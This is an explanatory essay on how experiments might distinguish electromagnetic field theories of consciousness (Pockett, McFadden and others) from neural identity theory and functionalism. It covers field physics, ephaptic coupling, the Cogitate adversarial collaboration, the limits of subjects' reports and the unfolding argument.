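# Experiments that could tell electromagnetic field theories of consciousness from neural and computational theories

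## The two kinds of theory and why ordinary brain recordings fit both

Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness, or field theories for short, hold that conscious experience is identical with, or carried by, certain patterns in the electric and magnetic field that the brain generates. Most consciousness researchers instead try to explain experience by the activity of neurons or by the computation that activity performs. These neural-computational theorists regard the field as a by-product that matters little to how the brain works. The disagreement goes back to the 1940s, when the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler proposed that visual images depend on electric currents spreading across the visual cortex. Jones (2013), in *Electromagnetic-Field Theories of Mind*, traces the idea from Köhler through about a dozen authors. Interest picked up again around 2000, but no experiment has settled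 the matter. The main obstacle is that neurons generate the field, so a change in one nearly always comes with a change in the other.

### Firing, synaptic currents and the field

Neurons signal to each other mainly by firing. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, a brief electrical pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels down its output fibre, the axon. At the end of the axon, the spike triggers the release of a chemical transmitter, which crosses a narrow gap, the synapse, to the next cell, often to one of its branching input fibres, called dendrites.

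The receiving cell produces most of the field. Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, describes this process in pyramidal cells, a common type of cortical neuron with one long dendrite that runs straight up towards the surface of the brain. Transmitter arriving near the top of this dendrite opens channels in the membrane, and positive ions flow in from the surrounding fluid, which becomes briefly negative. To complete the circuit, positive ions flow out lower down, near the cell body, and the fluid there becomes briefly positive. The active cell is now a small dipole, with a negative end and a positive end. One cell's dipole is probably too weak to measure from outside. But pyramidal cells stand side by side and point the same way, so when many of them receive input at the same moment, their dipoles add up. This produces a slowly varying voltage in the fluid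 outside the cells, called the local field potential (LFP).

The field depends on the geometry of the cells as much as on the timing of their activity. Stellate cells, which fill much of the cortex's fourth layer, have dendrites that point in all directions, so their dipoles largely cancel even when the cells are active. Two pieces of tissue with the same wiring and firing could therefore produce quite different fields. Spikes add little to an LFP because they are very short and brain tissue damps fast changes in voltage more than slow ones.

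Electroencephalography (EEG) records the sum of many LFPs through electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the weak magnetic field that the same ion currents produce. Poom (2026), in *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, puts the range of LFPs at about 0.1 to 300 Hz and says that little above 40 Hz gets through the skull. An EEG trace is therefore a blurred, low-frequency average over a large area. To follow firing, a researcher has to place a fine electrode close to the cells and pick out their spikes.

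Neural activity includes synaptic currents as well as spikes, and the LFP mostly reflects those currents. People often leave them out by framing the choice between theories as one between fields and spikes, as the title of *Fields or firings?* (Hunt and Jones, 2023) does. If a recording shows that the LFP follows experience and local spiking does not, experience could still be neural activity.

### What field theorists claim

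Much of the appeal of field theories comes from the unity of experience. A person looking at a face sees colour, outline and movement as one scene, although separate parts of the cortex process them. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, argues that neurons cannot combine this information. A neuron, like a logic gate in a computer, turns many inputs into one output a moment later, and by then the inputs may already have changed. The information comes together over time, along a chain of causes, but it never all exists in one physical thing at the same instant. The strength of a field at any point, by contrast, reflects all the surrounding charges together. The argument depends on the premise that a unified experience requires a unified physical carrier, which neural-computational theorists have no obvious reason to grant.

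Field theorists disagree about which field matters and what it does, and an experiment could refute one version while leaving another untouched.

Pockett identifies each experience with a three-dimensional pattern of local field potentials (LFPs) in the cortex. These patterns fade within a few millimetres, so they cannot reach the neurons that directly move the body, and Pockett accepts that consciousness therefore does not directly cause behaviour. In a later paper, *Consciousness Is a Thing, Not a Process* (2017), she adds that the pattern must still act on the neurons that generated it, because otherwise nobody could report an experience.

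According to McFadden's conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) theory, experience resides in information encoded in the brain-wide electromagnetic field, and this field influences which neurons fire by acting on voltage-sensitive channels in their membranes. McFadden estimates that the field disturbance from a single firing neuron reaches only about 200 others, so the theory depends on large groups of neurons firing in synchrony.

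Hunt and Schooler (2019), in *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem*, start from panpsychism, the view that all matter has at least a trace of mind. In their General Resonance Theory, small conscious parts combine into a larger consciousness when they oscillate at a shared frequency. Jones and Hunt (2023), in *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, write that electromagnetic fields are the primary seat of consciousness in this theory.

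In *A new variant of the electromagnetic field theory of consciousness*, Strupp (2024) objects to McFadden's appeal to interfering waves because nobody can recover the separate signals from the sum alone once several waves have merged, so information the theory needs may be lost. Strupp relies instead on electrostatic forces between charges and induction by moving charges, acting across the whole cortex.

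Hales and Ericson (2022) take the most sweeping position in *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap*, treating the brain as an electromagnetic field object from the atomic level up. On their view, the many known correlates of consciousness already describe what that field is doing. Hunt, Jones and colleagues (2024) similarly write in *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness* that most physicalist theories of consciousness are ultimately field theories, since all the matter of the brain is electromagnetic. Even if this is good physics, it removes the contrast an experiment would need. Spikes and synaptic currents are electromagnetic events too, and if they count as "the field" then no result could favour neurons over it. An experiment can test a narrower claim, that the pattern of the field around the cells affects experience beyond whatever the currents and spikes contribute.

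### Neural identity theory and functionalism

The neural-computational camp contains two views that are easy to confuse. Neural identity theorists hold that experience is the activity of biological neurons. The philosophers Place, Feigl and Smart developed this idea in the 1950s, and Francis Crick later restated it as the "astonishing hypothesis" that a person is no more than the behaviour of a vast assembly of nerve cells and their molecules. Functionalists hold that experience depends on functional organisation, meaning what a system's parts do and how they affect one another, regardless of what they are made of.

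Functionalists and neural identity theorists disagree about a machine that performs the same computation as a brain but contains no neurons. Functionalists expect it to have the same experiences as the brain, while neural identity theorists expect it to have none. For field theorists, the answer depends on what field the machine produces. They agree with neural identity theorists that the right computation is not enough for consciousness, but Pockett also agrees with functionalists that neurons are not necessary, because hardware could in principle generate the right field.

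This is why evidence against field theory would not settle the choice between neural identity theory and functionalism. Suppose surgeons cancelled the field in a patch of a patient's auditory cortex while synapses and firing carried on as before, and the patient still heard normally. That would count against field theory, but the neurons and their computation would both have survived the procedure, so the result would fit either of the other two theories. If the patient lost hearing instead, that would be hard to explain on either theory.

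An argument for field theories can also fail to distinguish them from neural theories. Poom, who defends field theories, points out that a simulated storm produces no rain and concludes that manipulating symbols does not produce consciousness. If the analogy works, it counts against functionalism, but a neural identity theorist can accept it and still think that the field is a by-product.

### Ephaptic coupling

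Ephaptic coupling occurs when electric fields outside cells affect neurons without a synapse. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (Hunt and MacIver, 2026) traces the term to Angelique Arvanitaki, who showed in squid that activity in one giant axon could affect another lying against it. Neuroscientists largely set the subject aside in the 1950s but returned to it in earnest after 2000, partly through experiments on brain slices. A neuron's channels respond to the voltage across its membrane, so an outside field that shifts this voltage slightly can advance or delay a spike in a cell already close to threshold. *The goo that binds us* (Hunt, 2026) cites evidence that fields as weak as 0.74 millivolts per millimetre can entrain spike timing, and places that strength within the range of the brain's own fields.

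Hunt takes this as support for the strong hypothesis that consciousness arises from the dynamics of the field, with firing mainly supplying the energy. That goes well beyond the evidence. Ephaptic coupling answers the old objection that the brain's field is too weak to do anything. But a neural identity theorist or a functionalist can treat the field as another influence on firing, alongside synapses and hormones, without supposing that it is conscious. The coupling also complicates experiments, since any change to the field may change the firing as well.

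### Why the recordings fit both

The same currents that pull a neuron towards or away from its firing threshold also create the field around it. When the neuron fires, it releases transmitter onto other cells, which produces more currents and fields there. So ordinary ways of altering a person's state of consciousness are likely to change both neural activity and the field.

Sleep and anaesthesia are the clearest cases. Large, slow waves dominate the EEG in deep sleep. Under anaesthesia the alpha rhythm (roughly 8 to 12 Hz) can persist, but Poom reports that it loses much of its synchrony across distant regions. When researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the cortex, the electrical response spreads widely in waking subjects but stays local in deep sleep. A field theorist interprets these findings as a field losing its large-scale organisation, while a neural theorist thinks distant groups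 of cells have stopped affecting one another in the usual way and the EEG is recording that change. Epileptic seizures don't settle the question either. They combine very strong fields with unconsciousness, which might seem to count against field theories, but McFadden and Strupp both reply that a field oscillating in unison carries too little information to support experience. Firing is also abnormally uniform during a seizure, so a functionalist can say much the same about the computation.

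Both kinds of theory lead us to expect synchrony in a conscious brain, and many studies do link conscious perception to neurons firing in step. McFadden argues that a field theory requires synchrony, because dipoles must line up in time to produce a strong field, whereas synchrony has no obvious purpose if neurons only pass signals through synapses. But Pascal Fries's theory of communication through coherence, which Strupp discusses, explains synchrony using only ordinary connections between neurons. In this theory, groups of neurons that oscillate together are receptive to each other's signals at the right moments, so synchrony selects which connections are effective.

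Perhaps the recording that best supports field theories comes from David Leopold's laboratory, in work McFadden describes. Monkeys pulled a lever when a red target disappeared from a screen. In V1 and V2, the earliest visual areas of the cortex, changes in the local field potential (LFP) at roughly 9 to 30 Hz correlated with the animals' perception of the target, but spiking did not. However, an LFP mostly reflects the input that cells receive, and some of the input to early visual areas returns from areas further along the visual pathway, where spiking does follow perception. Pockett cites experiments on binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the viewer perceives them in alternation. About 90 per cent of the cells recorded in two regions of the monkey temporal lobe fired only when the animal perceived the picture that most strongly activates them.

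Pockett proposes that firing in the temporal lobe starts the feedback that creates a conscious field in the early visual areas. A neural theorist can accept the same sequence but say that the experience consists in the exchange of signals between the two places, and that the LFP in V1 merely reflects the returning signals. Strupp, though a field theorist, grants that defenders of a spike code can always read cortical oscillations as a reflection of many synaptic inputs arriving together. Hunt makes the converse point in defence of field theories: evidence that firing causes some mental function can often serve equally well as evidence that fields cause it, because firing shapes the fields and so correlates with the function. But this also means that such evidence doesn't favour field theories over neural ones.

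Poom's November 2026 review describes EEG patterns as the most reliable physical correlates of conscious states and argues that they may give a direct view of what consciousness is made of. But Poom grants that neural activity and the field depend on each other so closely that their causal roles are difficult to distinguish, and that the support for field theories so far comes largely from correlations and from how naturally a field seems to fit the unity of experience. Poom asks for an experiment that alters the brain's own field without directly altering firing, though Poom admits this may be hard to do. Most field theorists also have not yet specified which configurations of the field are conscious, so it is unclear what such an experiment would have to change.

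## What a test must change and what it must hold fixed

An experiment can separate field theories from neural-computational theories only if the two sides expect different results. They disagree most clearly about a field-only manipulation, which changes the field in part of the brain without changing neural activity. Field theorists should expect this to change experience, while neural-computational theorists should expect no change. Whether anyone could carry out such a manipulation, even roughly, depends on how currents in the brain produce the field.

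### From currents to the field

Brain signals change slowly by the standards of electromagnetism. For signals below a few thousand hertz, researchers can leave out the terms in Maxwell's equations that link changing electric and magnetic fields, according to *LFPy*, a paper on software for simulating these signals. They can then treat brain tissue as a volume conductor, a continuous, weakly conducting material that neurons release current into and draw current from.

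In the simplest case, a current I enters the tissue at one point and spreads equally in all directions. At a distance r it has spread over a sphere of area 4πr², so the current density there is I/4πr². By Ohm's law, this density also equals the conductivity of the tissue, σ, times the drop in potential per unit of distance. *Computing extracellular electric potentials from neuronal simulations* (2020) integrates this to get a potential of I/4πσr. Contributions from separate sources add up, so for many sources the potential at a position r is:

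φ(r) = (1/4πσ) Σ Iₙ / |r − rₙ|

Here Iₙ is the current crossing a cell membrane at position rₙ. It is positive where current flows out of the cell and negative where it flows in.

The contribution of a single cell is tiny. *Deciphering the Contribution of Oriens-Lacunosum/Moleculare (OLM) Cells to Intrinsic θ Rhythms* gives the conductivity of the hippocampus as 0.3 siemens per metre. With that value, 1 nanoampere leaving a cell produces the following potential 0.1 mm away:

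10⁻⁹ / (4π × 0.3 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ volts, or about 2.7 microvolts

If one nanoampere left a cell at a single point, the potential 5 mm away would be about 53 nanovolts. But current that leaves a cell in one place must enter it somewhere else, and the two contributions partly cancel. If the current enters half a millimetre from where it leaves, the potential 5 mm away along the line of the cell is only about 5 nanovolts. The potential of such a dipole falls with the square of distance and its electric field with the cube, which is why Pockett thinks conscious field patterns reach only a few millimetres. But the dipoles of many cells add up, and *Synchronous Firing and Its Influence on the Brain's Electromagnetic Field* (McFadden, 2002) reports that electrodes implanted in patients pick up several hundred microvolts, and sometimes about a millivolt.

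The sum above assumes that the tissue is uniform and goes on forever. *Discrepancies between Multi-Electrode LFP and CSD Phase-Patterns* starts from a more general equation, which also covers tissue whose conductivity varies from place to place:

∇·(σ∇φ) = −I

In this version, I is the current source per unit volume. Boundaries also affect the potential. *Impedance Spectrum in Cortical Tissue* deals with a brain slice with an insulating plate on one side and conducting fluid on the other. Current cannot enter the plate, so the plate raises the potential nearby, as if a copy of each source lay at the mirror-image position behind it. A highly conducting boundary instead pulls the potential towards zero.

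### Three ways to change the field

The sources, the conductivity and the boundaries determine the equation's solution, apart from the choice of where to set zero, so an experimenter cannot change the field without changing at least one of them.

Barrett (2014), in *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics*, also locates consciousness in the field but disagrees with earlier field theorists. As Barrett reads them, Pockett and McFadden imply that if surgeons cut the outgoing connections from a slab of cortex, the person could still report the experience that the slab generates, because the field would carry it across the cut. Barrett replies that cutting synapses changes the field too, since neural and chemical activity generates all of it. Drugs and lesions pose the same problem for a test, because they also change neural activity and the field together.

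If the neural currents have to stay as they are, an experimenter has three options:

- **Change the medium.** A sheet of insulating or highly conducting material alters the conductivity and boundaries, and so shields one part of the brain from another's field.
- **Add sources.** Electrodes or coils can drive extra currents through the tissue, either to cancel the brain's own field or to impose a new pattern on it.
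- **Rearrange the sources in space.** The same cells, with the same connections and currents, produce a different field if their dipoles no longer line up. Nobody can do this to a living brain, so it means comparing brain areas with different anatomy, or engineering tissue or machines.

Poom describes an extreme rearrangement in a thought experiment. If optical fibres replaced the brain's connections, its neurons could be spread through the volume of the Earth, one to each cube about 2.2 km across, with signalling delays no longer than the original brain's. Someone could also scramble the neurons' positions while keeping every connection. The network would perform the same computation as before, but its neurons would no longer produce a joint field.

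An experimenter can add a second field to the one the brain generates, or change the material the brain's field passes through, even though Barrett is right that it makes no sense to think of that field and the neurons as existing independently of each other. It is harder to keep the neurons undisturbed, because of ephaptic coupling, the influence of electric fields on neurons. McFadden reports gradients of up to about 20 volts per metre in the cortex of experimental animals, and cites an estimate that the field across a cell membrane is roughly 3,000 times the field in the surrounding tissue. Across a membrane 5 nanometres thick, that comes to about 0.3 millivolts. McFadden's own figure for the brain's field, up to several millivolts, looks too high on these numbers, but changes of less than a millivolt can still influence firing in some cells.

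Experimenters would have to record spikes and synaptic currents throughout the experiment and decide beforehand how much change in them to accept. Above all, they need to hold fixed the activity that a neural theorist would identify with the experience. Firing in the later areas that produce the subject's answer must be free to change, or the subject could not report a difference.

### Could different currents produce the same field?

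McFadden also proposes the reverse experiment, which would hold the field fixed and vary the firing. McFadden argues that a full description of the firing determines the field, but that nobody could work back from the field to the firing, because many combinations of simpler waves can produce the same complex wave. Two patterns of firing that produce the same net field should therefore feel exactly the same. This is part of McFadden's eighth and last prediction, that consciousness should behave like a field.

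Two different patterns of membrane current cannot produce exactly the same field throughout the brain. Someone who knew the tissue's conductivity and the potential at every point could use the general equation to recover the current source at every point by calculating ∇·(σ∇φ). Neuroscientists do something like this at low resolution when they estimate current sources from a row of electrodes.

The ambiguity McFadden describes exists for electrodes outside the brain, because many arrangements of sources can produce the same EEG at the scalp. It also exists for a blurred map of the field, because neighbouring cells could swap roles without changing the field averaged over a cubic millimetre. If experience depends only on that average, the prediction would be testable in principle. Experimenters would need two firing patterns that produce the same averaged field but that a neural theorist expects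 to feel different, perhaps because the cells involved respond to different pictures. Nobody has run such a test.

Field theorists therefore need to say at what scale the field matters. If every detail of the field counts, a field theory distinguishes exactly the same brain states as a theory about membrane currents, and no comparison of ordinary brain states could tell the two theories apart. McFadden does not name a scale in his 2002 paper, though he notes that electrodes less than a millimetre apart can record quite different activity. Pockett suggests that patterns varying over 1 to 3 mm along the cortex may distinguish one experience from another within the same sense.

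### Predictions that both sides share

Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, point out that an experiment can decide between theories only where their predictions conflict. Much of the published evidence for field theories cannot decide between them and rival theories, because either the theories agree or one of them makes no prediction.

Pockett's 2012 paper lists seven predictions and describes four as successfully tested. Predictions 2 to 4 concern feedback. Signals from the senses first reach the cortex mainly through stellate cells, whose dipoles largely cancel. Feedback from other regions arrives on aligned pyramidal cells and produces a much stronger field. Pockett therefore expects conscious sensation to require feedback (prediction 2), to correlate with firing in the regions that send it (prediction 3), and to involve synchrony between those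 regions and the sensory cortex (prediction 4).

The evidence that vision requires feedback is fairly good. Much of it comes from transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a magnetic pulse briefly disrupts a patch of cortex. Pockett cites an experiment in which people lost awareness of motion if the pulse hit the early visual area V1 40 to 60 milliseconds after the stimulus, the motion area V5 after 60 to 80 milliseconds, or V1 again after 80 to 100 milliseconds. The second sensitive period in V1 suggests that signals have to return there from V5.

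But recurrent processing theory makes the same predictions. This theory, developed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, holds that content becomes conscious when signals loop back within the sensory cortex, and it gives the field no role. Several of the papers Pockett cites for prediction 2 are Lamme's own. Barrett says that the link between consciousness and recurrent processing motivated Pockett's hypothesis, while Pockett presents the hypothesis as an inference from the anatomy of motor areas, which lack the layer where stellate cells are most common. Either way, much of the supporting evidence was already published, so the hypothesis was unlikely to fail.

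Pockett's remaining predictions concern which brain areas can support experience (1), fields applied from outside (5 and 6) and cancelling local field potentials (7).

Most of McFadden's eight predictions have the same weakness as Pockett's feedback predictions. McFadden expects a stimulus's field to be strong enough to influence motor neurons directly when the stimulus reaches awareness, but not when it stays unconscious. Because the theory depends on synchrony, awareness should correlate with synchrony rather than with the amount of firing. McFadden cites an experiment from Wolf Singer's laboratory in which monkey neurons responding to two bars fired in step when the bars moved together and out of step when they moved in different directions. But Singer explains this in neural terms, as a way of linking cells that respond to features of the same object. McFadden also cites a 1999 EEG study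 that linked long-distance synchrony to seeing faces, but according to Pockett, later researchers could repeat the result only with a reference electrode on the nose that was picking up tiny eye movements.

McFadden also predicts that the field will become more complex as conscious thought does, that agents which disrupt the field's influence on neurons will cause unconsciousness, and that this influence will be strongest when people are alert. The support comes mostly from EEG results that a neural theorist would also expect. Evoked responses shrink when people get used to a stimulus, fall into deep sleep or go into a coma, and EEG complexity rises during creative thinking.

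McFadden's field theory also predicts that everyday external fields should barely affect the brain. He cites a calculation that a power-line field of 1,000 volts per metre produces only about 40 microvolts per metre inside the head. Neural theories also predict that a field that weak would do nothing.

A few of McFadden's ideas could separate the theories. A drug that blocked the field's influence on neurons but left synapses working normally would be very informative, but the anaesthetics he discusses also disrupt synchronous firing. He also suggests that people would become conscious of activity in places like the retina if the field from that activity could reach motor neurons. The closest evidence he offers is that tinnitus involves ephaptic transmission, but ephaptic transmission changes firing too. He expects more conscious animals to show stronger coupling between field and neurons,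 but testing this would require an independent way to rank animals by how conscious they are.

The timing of conscious experience can test particular neural and field theories, but it can't show whether the field matters. Recurrent activity begins about 100 to 150 milliseconds after a stimulus. Poom argues that conscious experience begins later, around the time of an EEG wave called the P300, and that this supports field theories. If Poom is right about the timing, that would count against recurrent processing theory, but also against Pockett's field theory, which links experience to feedback at 100 to 200 milliseconds. Late timing would also fit global neuronal workspace theory, a neural theory that ties conscious access to late, widespread activity.

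### What each theory expects

The table below shows what each kind of theory should predict if an experimenter holds the right things fixed. Many entries follow from a theory's central claim rather than from predictions its supporters have published.

| Test | Field theory | Neural identity theory | Functionalism | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record feedback, synchrony or EEG during perception | They vary with experience | They vary with experience | They vary with experience | Yes, many times |
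| Shield one region from another's field, with connections intact | Experience becomes less unified if the field spans both regions (McFadden, Strupp); little change if conscious fields are local (Pockett) | No change | No change | Only roughly, in animals, with behaviour as the measure |
| Cancel the field in one region while synapses keep working | The matching experience changes or disappears | No change | No change | No |
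| Add a patterned field without changing firing | Experience changes | No change | No change | Researchers have applied fields, but without holding firing fixed |
| Vary the firing but keep the same coarse field | Same experience, if only the coarse field matters | Experience may change | Experience may change if the computation does | No |
| Compare the shape of the field with reported experience | Shape helps predict experience even when neural activity is known | Shape adds nothing | Shape adds nothing | Only as correlations |
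| Keep neurons and wiring the same but change their layout | Experience changes or disappears | No change | No change | No |
| Build a machine with the brain's computation but not its field | No human-like experience | No experience | Same experience as the brain | No |
| Build a machine with the brain's field but a different computation | Experience, on Pockett's version | No experience | Depends on the computation | No |

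Changing the layout of neurons would be the cleanest test in theory, because cells, connections and firing could all stay the same, but it is also among the hardest to carry out. McFadden argues that a robot with electronic parts in place of neurons would behave differently from a person, because the field would no longer influence its motor output. To match the brain's computation for a machine test, engineers would also have to reproduce that influence in some other way.

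### Agreeing on the predictions in advance

A table like this is useful only if both sides accept it before they see the results. Suppose experimenters cancel the field in part of the visual cortex and the subject sees normally. A field theorist could say they cancelled the wrong frequencies or too small an area. If the subject stops seeing, a neural theorist could say the electrodes disturbed cells nobody was recording from. Either explanation might be correct, but if theorists can add such explanations after seeing the results, no result will count against either theory.

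The Cogitate consortium dealt with this problem in a test of two other theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory, consciousness arises when the brain amplifies information and broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a large part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and should be found mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers to agree on the experiment, the predictions and what would count as failure. The consortium published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, February 2023), four months before presenting its first results.

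*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the full results. In the experiment, 256 people saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Neutral teams recorded brain activity with functional MRI in 120 people, MEG in 102, and electrodes inside the skull in 34 patients with epilepsy. For MRI and MEG, they used a third of the data to refine their analyses and kept the rest for the test.

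The theories predicted different responses to the varying durations. Integrated information theorists expected activity at the back of the brain to last as long as the picture did. Workspace theorists expected a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. In the patients, 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked the duration, which was enough for integrated information theory to pass this test. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. But the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony within the back of the brain that integrated information theorists had also predicted. The consortium declined to name a winner, and Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* called the result "effectively a draw". *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories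 of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice.

Both groups predicted synchrony during conscious perception, though in different places and for different lengths of time. On the measure the consortium had chosen in advance, the only synchrony between regions was brief and at low frequencies. A later exploratory analysis found some synchrony at higher frequencies, and few electrodes covered the earliest visual areas. Still, the result is a problem for any field theory in which seeing a picture requires sustained, long-distance synchrony at high frequencies.

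Ferrante and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the theories' predictions about where and when consciousness appears in the brain, not their mathematical or computational cores. A theorist could revise those predictions and keep the core. Field theorists have even more freedom to do this. If experiments ruled out the particular field pattern Pockett proposes, someone could suggest another pattern and keep the general theory.

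Cogitate could also rely on recordings, because the two theories it tested predicted activity in different parts of the brain. Field and neural theorists can attribute an experience to the same place at the same moment, so an experiment to separate their theories has to intervene in the brain. For a cancellation experiment, they would need to agree on the brain area and frequencies, how much of the field the electrodes must remove, how much change in spikes and synaptic currents is acceptable, and which reports would count as a lost experience. Field theorists would also have to say whether a failed prediction would count only against one proposed field pattern or against the whole idea that the field carries experience.

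## What a subject's report can and cannot show

Nobody can observe another person's experience directly, so experimenters rely on reports, meaning speech, button presses or any other behaviour that indicates what someone is experiencing. People need firing neurons to produce a report, so changing the field can affect a report only if it changes what some neurons do. This is a problem for testing field theories, even with better electrodes, because a neural theorist can attribute any change in experience to those neurons.

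### Why a perfect manipulation would be uninformative

If surgeons cancelled the electromagnetic field in a patient's auditory cortex during a steady tone, and every neuron in the brain kept firing exactly as it would have otherwise, the patient would still report hearing the tone. Speech depends on muscles in the mouth and throat, which contract when motor neurons fire, and those neurons would be firing as usual. A neural theorist would believe the report, but a field theorist could say that the experience of the tone had vanished and the patient reported it regardless.

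Asking the patient again afterwards would not help, because the patient would sincerely remember an unbroken tone. Lasting memories depend on changes at synapses, which depend on neural activity, and that activity was the same as it would have been with the field in place.

If the patient says they didn't hear the tone, some neurons must have fired differently. A neural theorist can say that this change in firing stopped the patient from hearing the tone, or that it only changed the answer.

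In symbols, if N is all the neural activity leading up to a report R, then:

R = g(N)

Here g stands for whatever the nerves and muscles do with that activity. The field can affect R only by affecting N, so holding all of N fixed also fixes R.

A useful experiment can therefore hold fixed only part of N and must leave the later firing free to change. It then matters a great deal how the field could affect the neurons that produce the report.

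### Pockett's fields and the spoken report

Pockett originally thought the ability of fields to make neurons fire was a strength of her theory, because it explained how consciousness could cause behaviour. In 2002 she objected to her own idea because the fields are too local to cause behaviour directly. She writes that the objection seemed fatal until she gave up the assumption that consciousness directly causes voluntary behaviour.

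Pockett's evidence comes from experiments on the timing of decisions. Benjamin Libet found that brain activity leading up to a spontaneous movement starts about 350 milliseconds before the moment people say they decided to move. In a later experiment, researchers misled people into thinking they had moved later than they really had, and they then gave a later time for the decision too. Pockett concludes that we work out afterwards when our actions must have started, rather than experiencing the start itself.

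Experiments on conscious decisions may show that these decisions do not start movements. They are much weaker evidence that hearing a tone has no influence on the words "I hear a tone". They also make reports seem less trustworthy, because participants sincerely described experiences they had partly inferred from later events.

Pockett's main test would hold the voltage outside some cortical cells constant while their synapses keep working, and she proposes verbal report as the measure. She wants to run it on people eventually because they can say whether an experience is present, and she thinks the chance of treating chronic pain would justify the surgery. But if conscious fields had no effect on behaviour, patients would keep reporting pain even if it had gone.

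In a 2009 study, surgeons stimulated the brains of awake patients. When they stimulated the parietal cortex, patients reported wanting to move, and with stronger stimulation they believed they had moved, although their muscles were inactive. When they stimulated the premotor area, patients moved visibly but denied having moved. Pockett takes the denials as evidence that motor areas do not generate conscious experience, as her hypothesis predicts. The denials support this only if an experience in those areas would have affected what the patients said.

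She can avoid the contradiction by stressing the word "directly". A conscious field in the auditory cortex might change the firing of cells a fraction of a millimetre away, and those cells could pass the effect through ordinary synapses to the areas that control speech. The claim in her 2017 paper that the field must act on the neurons that generated it suggests this reading. Reports could then reflect a change in the field, but only because the field had first changed some firing nearby.

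### If local firing stays the same

Field theorists have a better reply if the field affects only a few cells. Suppose cancelling the field shifts the spikes of a few output cells whose axons lead towards the speech areas. The patient now says the tone has gone, although the neurons that encode it fire exactly as before.

This result would prove that the field is one of the causal steps between hearing a tone and reporting it, but not that the field is the experience of the tone. A neural theorist could say that the patient still heard the tone but the information no longer reached the speech areas. Or the experience might depend on activity at a later step, and have disappeared when that activity changed.

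The patient sincerely denies hearing anything, so a theorist who says the patient still heard the tone, but who trusts reports in other experiments, needs a reason to distrust this one. A theorist who places the experience at a later stage of processing can accept the denial. The result would therefore be awkward mainly for theorists who locate hearing in the auditory cortex itself, as a supporter of recurrent processing theory might. Global workspace theorists place experience later and would have little trouble with it.

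Pockett writes that if changing only the field changed an experience, the simplest explanation would be that the field is the experience. She also considers the possibility that the field merely accompanies something unknown, perhaps something non-physical. But a neural theorist can offer a much more ordinary explanation, that the field changed the firing of some neurons and this firing changed the experience.

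### When the field is one of the causes of firing

McFadden avoids Pockett's difficulty because in his theory the conscious field helps determine what people do. He says that only fields with access to a motor system are candidates for a scientific notion of consciousness. If he is right, a large enough change in the conscious field should affect reports.

He also uses reports to decide what is conscious, defining conscious information as the information in the brain that correlates with what people report. But he acknowledges that many things in the brain would fit this definition, including the movement of ions and transmitters and even blood flow. He singles out the field by arguing that only a field can unify information, a claim that no report can test.

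A neural theorist can accept McFadden's whole causal account, in which neural currents produce a field, the field affects neural firing, and the firing leads to a report. McFadden places the experience in the field, while the neural theorist places it in the neural activity and treats the field as one more cause of firing. Both would still make the same predictions about what people say.

Suppose experimenters could remove the field and restore its effects on firing by some other means. McFadden should expect the experience to disappear, while a neural theorist should expect it to remain. But the subject would give a normal report in either case, because the firing had been restored.

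One of the predictions that McFadden listed as untested in 2020 concerns the P300 wave, which often accompanies a decision about how to respond to a stimulus. He expects suitably shaped radio-frequency or microwave fields to strengthen or inhibit the response, depending on the fields' frequency and phase. These frequencies are an odd choice, since he suggests that everyday fields have no effect on the brain partly because their frequencies do not match those of brain waves. A positive result would show only that fields can influence responses, which neural theorists who accept ephaptic coupling already believe.

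### The unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) use the limits of reports to make a general argument about which theories of consciousness science can test. They criticise what they call causal structure theories, which hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. Their main examples are recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory. Both imply that a purely feedforward network, in which signals travel only one way, is unconscious.

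Their argument has four premises:

1. Scientists have to test theories of consciousness with physical measurements that are based on people's reports.
2. For any network with feedback there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell two such networks apart without measuring what happens inside them.
4. Scientists cannot assume at the outset that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.

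The second premise comes from mathematical results showing that both kinds of network can approximate any function to any desired accuracy, although the feedforward version often needs many more neurons. Stimulating the brain does not avoid the argument, because Doerig and colleagues treat a magnetic pulse or an electrode current as one more input. They conclude that causal structure theories are false if the feedforward network can be conscious, and outside science if supporters insist that it is unconscious even though it passes every test.

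They also explain how to attach an extra network with feedback and then undo that network's effect on the output. Someone could use this method to build a system that reports seeing a cat when, according to integrated information theory, it is smelling ham.

The mathematical results do not count against field theories, because they concern what a network computes and not what field it produces. But a similar argument applies to field theories if the second premise is changed to say that, for any brain, there could be a system that behaves identically and generates a different field. One example would be a fast enough computer simulation that included the field's effects on firing. McFadden doubts that ordinary computers can match conscious minds, but he also says that a computer could use Maxwell's equations to work out how iron filings settle around a magnet. A computer could presumably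 calculate the influence of the brain's field too.

This version limits what reports can show when researchers compare a brain with a machine. It has less force against an experiment that compares one person's reports with and without a field manipulation, because the reports may differ between the two conditions. The problem is then how to interpret the difference.

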